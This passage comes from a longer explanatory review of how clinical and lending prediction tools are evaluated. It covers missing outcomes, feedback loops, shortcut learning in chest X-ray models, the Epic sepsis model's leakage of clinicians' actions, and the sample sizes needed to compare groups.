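The score also seemed less accurate for poorer applicants. Its mean squared error was 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when Γ reached 1.69, so missing outcomes can explain the gap only if unfunded applicants could be at least that much riskier than similar funded ones. The loan records don't show whether they are, but a bank's staff may know enough to judge. Rambachan and colleagues also show how to derive limits from other evidence, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card, or from the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict officials.

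*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends these methods to the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. It can give exact estimates of these trade-offs only if outcomes are missing at random, and can give only ranges when officials act on unrecorded information. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend the methods to the case where a hospital wants to know how a tool will perform on its own patients, but the developer's hospital tested only some of its patients for the disease. Their method reweights the tested patients to represent both the untested ones and the new hospital's population.

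Ulichney and Coston tried their method on US intensive care records, using four conditions that show up only if a doctor orders a particular laboratory test. For a blood marker of heart strain, the unadjusted error from the original hospital was significantly lower than their estimate for two of the three new hospitals. They could not check which figure was right, because nobody knows the untested patients' results. The method also assumes that the recorded data explain which patients doctors tested. The tool's inputs were demographics, admission details and the type of unit, but a doctor at the bedside notices much more. In simulations where a hidden factor strongly influenced both testing and disease, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including their own.

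### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once a tool is in use, it can affect whose outcomes become known and change the outcomes themselves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the two problems in one mathematical framework. In its worked example, a bank that adopts the tool collects repayment data only on people the tool approves, so it never finds out how many good borrowers the tool refuses.

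In medicine, an alert can look wrong because it led to treatment that prevented the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and a tool flags 200 of them as likely to return within a month. Without extra care, 100 of the 200 would return, along with 40 of the other 800. The hospital gives every flagged patient a follow-up appointment, which prevents 60% of their readmissions.

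| | Without follow-up | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients readmitted | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other patients readmitted | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Measured sensitivity | 71% | 50% |
| Measured false positive rate | 12% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Every measure of accuracy gets worse because the hospital has prevented 60 readmissions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes routine statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment. Such a test would correctly detect a change here, but a manager who took the change to mean that the tool was failing might switch off a tool that works.

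Retraining on the new data could be worse. Only 20% of these patients now return, so an updated model would learn that people like them are at fairly low risk. If it stopped flagging them, they would lose their appointments, and the share who return would rise back to half.

### When a harmful policy improves the score

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Doctors who expect a patient in a coma to recover poorly may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies, as predicted. Mertens, King and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021), which focuses on how it hides errors. If the patient would have recovered with continued life support, nobody finds out, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

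*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, and a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone below that threshold. These patients' survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show it.

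van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a tool can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises. In their main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life, then decides to spare those who will not live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

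In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 50 of the fast-growing group survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the fast-growing group does not receive radiotherapy, only 30 of them survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

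A rising AUC can also be good news, depending on what the tool predicts and whom the hospital treated before. van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
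| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row and the hospital with follow-up appointments is in the last. The table applies only when the tool sorts patients into two groups by one feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, and the researchers did not look for a tool that had done this in a real hospital. But in their simulations, harmful policies raised AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

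Calibration behaves differently. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. The radiotherapy model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% now survive, so it would fail a calibration check. So would the tool at the hospital with the follow-up appointments, which predicts a 50% readmission rate when 20% return. To tell harm from benefit, somebody has to check whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted and rule out other causes of the change.

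### Monitoring a tool that people act on

One common remedy is to score the tool only on patients who got no extra treatment in response to its warnings. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses this for a tool that warns of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool predicts what will happen under standard care, so an evaluator might leave out everyone who received antibiotics because of a warning. But doctors probably had reasons for not treating the others, who may have been less ill than their scores suggested.

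In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), a team that included FDA staff, compared ways to deal with this. The most reliable data come from randomising treatment. If the hospital in the example withheld follow-up from one in five flagged patients at random, about 20 of those 40 patients would be readmitted, which would show that the tool's 50% prediction was still right. But follow-up would have prevented about 12 of those 20 readmissions, so randomising would harm some patients.

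Without randomisation, the monitor can estimate each patient's chance of getting follow-up and give more weight to those who were unlikely to receive the care they got. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the patients' outcomes, and if every kind of patient had some chance of each option. Feng and colleagues point out that the second condition is more likely to fail when the tool is accurate. If clinicians trust the tool enough to treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated flagged patients to test it on.

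A different design avoids the weights. The tool gives two predictions for each patient, one with follow-up and one without, and the monitor checks the one that matches the care the patient received. It looks for any group of patients whose predictions are overconfident. In twelve simulated settings where the tool's performance dropped partway through, this check was consistently the best at detecting the drop among the methods that allowed for feedback. A monitor that ignored feedback was the quickest when performance fell for all patients but among the slowest in some other settings.

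Unless the hospital randomises treatment, the check still assumes that clinicians did not act on important unrecorded information. An alarm is also harder to interpret than a fall in a familiar measure, because it may come from one small group for whom the tool was never well calibrated. Feng and colleagues nevertheless consider the version without randomisation a reasonable choice for their readmission tool.

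Researchers cannot randomise the withdrawal of life support from coma patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) divides cardiac arrest patients into two sets. The researchers use ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and ask experts to judge how the others would have recovered. This separates guesses from observed outcomes, but experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism would confirm the same mistaken predictions.

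These methods all measure whether the predictions are accurate. To find out whether a tool helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give the tool to some caregivers but not others and compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would have shown more deaths under the radiotherapy policy, regardless of the AUC. Hospitals can't repeat a trial for every software update, so *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using data from an earlier trial to validate later versions. The earlier trial should be most informative about patients for whom the old and new versions give the same output. Where the outputs differ, the hospital again lacks some of the outcomes it needs.

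## Can a tool pass its test by using clues that will be missing in practice?

A test can mislead because of its inputs, even when every outcome is known and every label is right. A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable link to the condition of interest, such as the portable X-ray machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Leakage occurs when the model or its test receives information that would not be available in real use. For example, a lender's records might include a field that staff fill in only after a borrower misses a payment. A model that uses this field will predict past defaults very well, but the field will be blank for every new applicant. Leakage can also run from the training data into the test, as when one patient has X-rays in both, or when a language model was trained on the benchmark questions.

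A test set from the same source contains the same clues, as with the portable machine, so both faults raise a model's score. The clues can be crude, as some early research on COVID-19 shows. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published models were trained on comparison images from a public database of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from small children.

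### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They never divided a patient's images between the training and test data, so the networks could not score better by recognising patients. They used X-rays from Indiana University's patient network only for external validation.

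A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks the pneumonia image higher 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the time. It ties in another 25% of pairs, and counting half of those gives an AUC of about 0.86.

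A network could easily apply such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

To find out whether the pneumonia models exploited this, the researchers drew five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

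| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the models did on the internal test, but they did no better on the images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the external figures are imprecise, and chance could explain the differences among them. The rise in the internal figures is too large to be explained by chance.

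The problem can remain even when all the data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

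### COVID-19, collapsed lungs and race

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) found that models trained to detect COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a second collection, which came from a single region, but models trained on it also did well on held-out images from that collection and badly on images from elsewhere.

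Moving a model to a new site can also change how it treats different groups. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe an experiment they published in 2021 alongside a review of FDA files. They trained one pneumothorax model at each of three sites (the NIH, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston) and tested each model at all three. The models performed substantially worse outside the site where they were trained. The Stanford model was almost 10% less accurate at the other two sites, according to Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021).

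On the Boston patients, the model trained in Boston had an AUC 0.024 higher for white patients than for Black patients. For the two models trained elsewhere, the gaps were 0.043 and 0.109. These gaps are 1.8 and 4.5 times as large, though the brief's main text describes those factors as drops in accuracy. A Boston hospital that relied on the developer's own test could therefore have installed a tool with more than four times the racial gap of one trained on its own patients.

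Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in patient demographics, but their experiment cannot separate these from differences in scanners, in how sick the patients were, or in how each site produced its labels. Labelling also differed between sites in the study by Zech and colleagues, whose software labelled a Mount Sinai image positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A fall in performance at a new hospital shows that the original test result doesn't apply there, but it takes further work to show that a shortcut caused the fall.

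### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, released a tool in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics to only 183 of the patients it caught.

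The two figures measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in essence built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the disagreement was over how to define sepsis and its timing.

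The tool's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the order adds that suspicion to the data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of them before they meet the formal criteria, and also in 95 of the other 950, and order antibiotics for all 135. A program that raises an alarm at every antibiotic order has a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.85, but doctors already suspect sepsis in every patient it flags. If an evaluator counts only alarms raised before the order, there are none, and the AUC is 0.5. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in another group of patients, the program will also be less sensitive for that group. For example, if they suspected only 25 of 50 cases before the criteria were met, its sensitivity would be 50%.

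Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how far Epic's tool depended on such information. They tested the tool three times on 77,582 stays at the same university's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time using the highest score a patient had received before a given moment. Their sign that clinicians had recognised the problem was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

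| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the patients who triggered an alarm had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so even scores from before that point could reflect doctors' suspicions in most cases. The AUC was 0.61 for scores from before any order for fluids, but 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

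Part of the fall arises because less information about the patient is available early in a stay. A typical record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from the harder task and the rest from reliance on clinicians' decisions. The split is rough, since the two models differ in other ways, but whatever the cause, Epic's model would have fallen short for a hospital that wanted early warnings.

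Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study's findings and Epic's response could both be true, because an alarm that comes after the first laboratory order can still remind a busy team to finish the treatment, and the AUC does not measure that benefit.

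### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It defines sepsis by the international Sepsis-3 standard, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Epic's documents also described it as less reliant on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The inputs still include procedures and medications given, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes, so clinicians' decisions can still affect the score.

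*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the new version. The study followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For scores from before the patient met the criteria, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore does much more than repeat what doctors have already written down. It still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

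Some leakage may remain in the labels. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats for infection can't count as a case. If nobody treated the ten overlooked patients in the worked example, they would count as healthy, and the antibiotic program's sensitivity would rise from 80% to 100%. The study's fairness audit has the same limitation. It found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what each group's rate of sepsis would explain, but it would not detect doctors' failures to recognise sepsis in one group.

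The new version's alarms were also live during the study, while the old version ran silently. An alarm could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient a case, which would raise the measured accuracy of only the new version. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alarms could have inflated its accuracy, but recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, so the effect was probably small. The tool also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. The study excluded patients who met the criteria before then, and they made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases at the four sites.

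Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### What external validation misses

External validation is the most direct check on shortcuts specific to one hospital, but a single outside site is a weak test. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the old sepsis model's performance varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations. With that much variation, a developer who could choose the test site could easily find one that gave a flattering result.

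Pooling test images from several sites can hide a tool's poor performance at any one of them. When Zech and colleagues added Indiana's images to those from the other two hospitals, the jointly trained model's AUC rose slightly, to 0.934, even though its AUC on Indiana's images alone was only 0.815. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images had an AUC of 0.802 on images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the NIH, but 0.862 when the two sets were pooled. A regulator who asks for data from several sites therefore needs separate results for each one.

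Some clues, such as antibiotic orders and chest tubes, also exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a large pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the pocket of air. A model that detects tubes will pass an external test wherever the X-rays include treated patients, then miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet. External validation can't expose a model's reliance on these clues unless the test also excludes information that wouldn't be available when the model is used.

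A model trained locally, like Epic's new version, can score well on the same hospital's later patients by using any local clue that still holds. This does little harm while the clue lasts, but the model could fail when the hospital buys new scanners or changes its routine for ordering tests.

### Cutting off late information and hiding parts of an image

To exclude late information, an evaluator has to decide when the tool's answer would still be useful. The formal onset of sepsis is convenient to use but probably too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Even data from before the first order can reflect staff suspicion, because a worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure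 more often before anyone orders a test. If nobody recorded when the suspicion began, the evaluator can't set the cut-off there.

With images, evaluators can remove the suspect clue and see whether performance falls. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for two large chest X-ray collections by leaving out images that show chest drains, and the models' performance dropped. The drop is consistent with the models using drains as a clue to pneumothorax, but patients without drains may also have smaller pneumothoraces that are harder to see. Whatever the reason for the drop, sensitivity in untreated patients is the relevant figure for a tool meant to find new cases.

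Masking part of the image works only for clues that somebody has thought of and that stay in one place. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal token would have left dozens of other clues. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs, and their models still detected differences between the sources. They suggested that sicker patients might have been lying down for the X-ray, or that a COVID-19 ward might have had its own machine, either of which could leave traces in the lung area of the image.

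Newer tools search for clues that nobody has named in advance or test several suspected clues together. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) combines methods from research on shortcuts, fairness and causality in one framework for medical images. One of these methods, probing, trains a simple model to recover a fact, such as the patient's race or the scanner used, from a network's internal representation. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information when it predicts disease.

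### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a way to test whether a model uses information about a patient's age, as well as whether it encodes it. They gave a chest X-ray model a second output that predicts age from the same internal representation. During training, they controlled how strongly errors in the age prediction changed that representation. A positive setting made it encode more information about age, while a negative setting reversed the changes and removed some of that information. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, then measured how accurately age could be recovered from each model and how fair the model was, based on how much its true and false positive rates varied with age. If models that encode age more strongly are consistently less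 fair, age is acting as a shortcut.

They tried this on effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using the NIH X-rays. The rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. They then dropped selected patients from the training data so that those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

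The experiment also shows why probing can mislead. Among models from which age could be recovered equally well, to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the matched data and 47% in those trained on the skewed data. Both groups held the same amount of age information, but only the skewed data had trained them to rely on it.

The test suggested that a skin model was not using age as a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly change the unfairness (correlation 0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest looking for other causes, such as acne that looks different in older skin, too few examples, or poorer labels. The negative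 result is not very firm, however, because the correlation was close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

The test covers only the attribute the evaluator chooses, needs that attribute to be recorded, and becomes unreliable when a group is small. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. Because it scores fairness against the test labels, errors in one group's labels can distort the result. It also requires retraining the model many times, which a developer can do but a regulator who has only the finished product cannot.

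### When a group-related clue is legitimate

Doctors routinely use age and sex in diagnosis, and a model that ignored them could be worse for patients. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. On this view, a test that treats every use of a group-related clue as a fault would push developers to discard useful medical information.

Brown and colleagues accept the point and define a shortcut as the use of an attribute that affects fairness without considerably improving performance. By that standard, their results differ by disease. For effusion, models that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so some of the lost information was useful. For an enlarged heart, in X-rays from another large collection, unfairness between Black and white patients was greater in models that encoded race more strongly.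 Some models that encoded race less strongly were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so there is little reason to prefer the original.

Even a real link between a group and a disease can lead to errors. The link may be weaker in the population where a hospital uses the tool, or the model may give it too much weight compared with what the image shows. The tool is then most likely to miss the disease in patients whose group rarely gets it, such as men with breast cancer or people with dark skin and melanoma. An evaluator can report sensitivity for these patients separately, if the test set contains enough of them.

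Brown and colleagues let the user decide how large an improvement counts as considerable. A cancer clinic might accept a clue that helps the tool find many more tumours overall, even if the tool then misses a few in an unusual group. In hiring or lending, the law may forbid using a clue that makes the tool less accurate for one group, however well the clue predicts overall.

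## How far can a measured gap between groups be trusted?

A measured gap between two groups can come from the tool, from differences between the people in the test set, or from chance. Evaluators often break a test set down by group only after they have collected it, when it is too late to recruit more people. Each group can then have too few people to rule out chance as the cause of a gap.

### How many sick people a test needs

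Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so its precision depends on how many sick people from each group are in the test. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

sick people. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 196 per group. If 5% of people have the disease, the evaluator has to test about 3,920 people from each group to find them.

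Comparing two groups takes many more, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the true sensitivity is 85% in one group and 80% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a "power" of 80%), the study needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

or about 900 sick people in each group. At 5% prevalence, that means testing 18,000 people per group.

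Few datasets are that large. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 datasets used to test commercial tools for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Each dataset needed 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points for each sex. Fourteen of the 21 were probably too small. One study had 1,232 patients but would have needed 2,798.

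That standard is still lenient, because it concerns the precision of each estimate rather than the difference between them. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% requires about 680 people with tuberculosis in each group, according to the second formula. If the disease was equally common in men and women, only the two largest datasets, with 12,890 and 23,954 patients, had that many in each group.

An overall result can't fill the gap. If a group makes up a share *x* of the sick people and the tool's overall sensitivity is *S*, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

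1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*,

which assumes that everyone the tool missed belonged to that group. Walston and colleagues applied this to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray tool with an average sensitivity of 84% across 64 published results. Women made up 47% of patients on average, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the sick, an overall sensitivity of 86% doesn't even rule out zero. Such extremes are very unlikely, but only results for the group itself can exclude them.

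### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

With 196 sick people in each group, a study has only about a 26% chance of finding a significant difference when the true rates are 85% and 80%. Even if the study found 85% in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend seven points in either direction.

CXRDetectAI's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 99.2% in men and 94.4% in women, which is consistent with a test on 119 men and 71 women who had the condition. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 13 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that the tool is less sensitive for women, but it doesn't rule out a gap large enough to matter to a hospital.

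An evaluator who wants to claim that a tool performs equally well in two groups has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the true sensitivity is 85% in both groups and the limit is five points, the usual test needs about 870 sick people per group for an 80% chance of success. Showing that a gap is small takes about as many people as detecting one.

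Small studies can also exaggerate gaps. With 196 sick people per group, an observed gap has to be at least about 7.5 points to reach statistical significance. If the true gap is five points, every study of this size that finds it significant will overstate it by about half or more. Auditors who compare many groups are likely to find some gaps by chance. In 20 independent comparisons of a tool that works equally well for everyone, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

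### What companies disclose

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. For 95.5% of the devices, the summary did not describe the demographics of the study participants. For 91.3%, it contained no bias assessment (separate results for groups such as men and women). Only 17 devices had results by race or ethnicity.

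Fewer than half the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. If a study of 300 people included 150 who were sick, 75 of them women, a measured sensitivity of 85% for women would have a margin of error of eight points either way. For a group that made up 15% of the sick, the same sensitivity would have a margin of about 15 points. Disclosure has improved, however, with bias assessments for 19.3% of devices cleared since 2021, up from 2.5% of earlier ones.

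Journal articles don't make up for what the summaries omit. Walston and colleagues also reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Most (392) described their patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the tool's results for them, including eight that did so for race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report results by group.

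Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial. Nine of those trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported one by race or ethnicity. The count leaves out most tests on stored images, including the kind NeurocareAI ran, so it shows how rare trials are but doesn't measure how often companies compare groups.

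All three reviews rely on public information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may omit information the company gave the FDA, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the agency also monitors devices in ways the public can't see. FDA reviewers may therefore have seen results by group for many of the 631 devices without a public bias assessment, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices can't tell whether they did.

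### The chest X-ray dispute

Even a gap measured on a very large collection can be hard to interpret. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on 707,626 images from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital; CheXpert, from Stanford; and the NIH X-rays. One of the networks' outputs was "no finding", meaning that the image showed no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease listed in their records whom the model marked "no finding". This is a false positive rate in which "positive" means healthy. They used the same threshold for everyone.

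Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, but men and people over 80 had the highest rates in the NIH collection. The NIH Clinical Center admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying, and the collection included few people over 80.

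Groups with a high underdiagnosis rate tended to have a low overdiagnosis rate, which is the share of healthy patients whom the model marked as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, arguing that a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. They warned that such models could amplify doctors' tendency to overlook disease in the same groups.

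Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show this. One objection was that a random split carries doctors' labelling mistakes into the test set, where they can hide a biased model's gap or make a fair model look unequal. To trust the measured gap, a reader has to assume that the test labels are largely correct. Because the split is random, the training labels must then be largely correct too, and the model can't have learned its bias from them.

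That argument counts against bias learned from faulty labels but doesn't exclude other causes. A model trained on perfect labels can still do worse for an underrepresented group, or lean towards "no finding" in a group that is usually healthy.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the labels were noisy. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. In an earlier check, its "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly added labels lower the score. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves called for careful audits of such software. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, called the labels "silver" at best and warned that errors in them could affect measures of fairness.

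The remaining objection was that the groups differed in age and in how often they were ill. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black patients. Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues expected a single threshold to produce unequal error rates when groups differ like this, but they did not suggest that the models were fair. In a second letter to the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues raised a related concern.

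### One threshold, two groups

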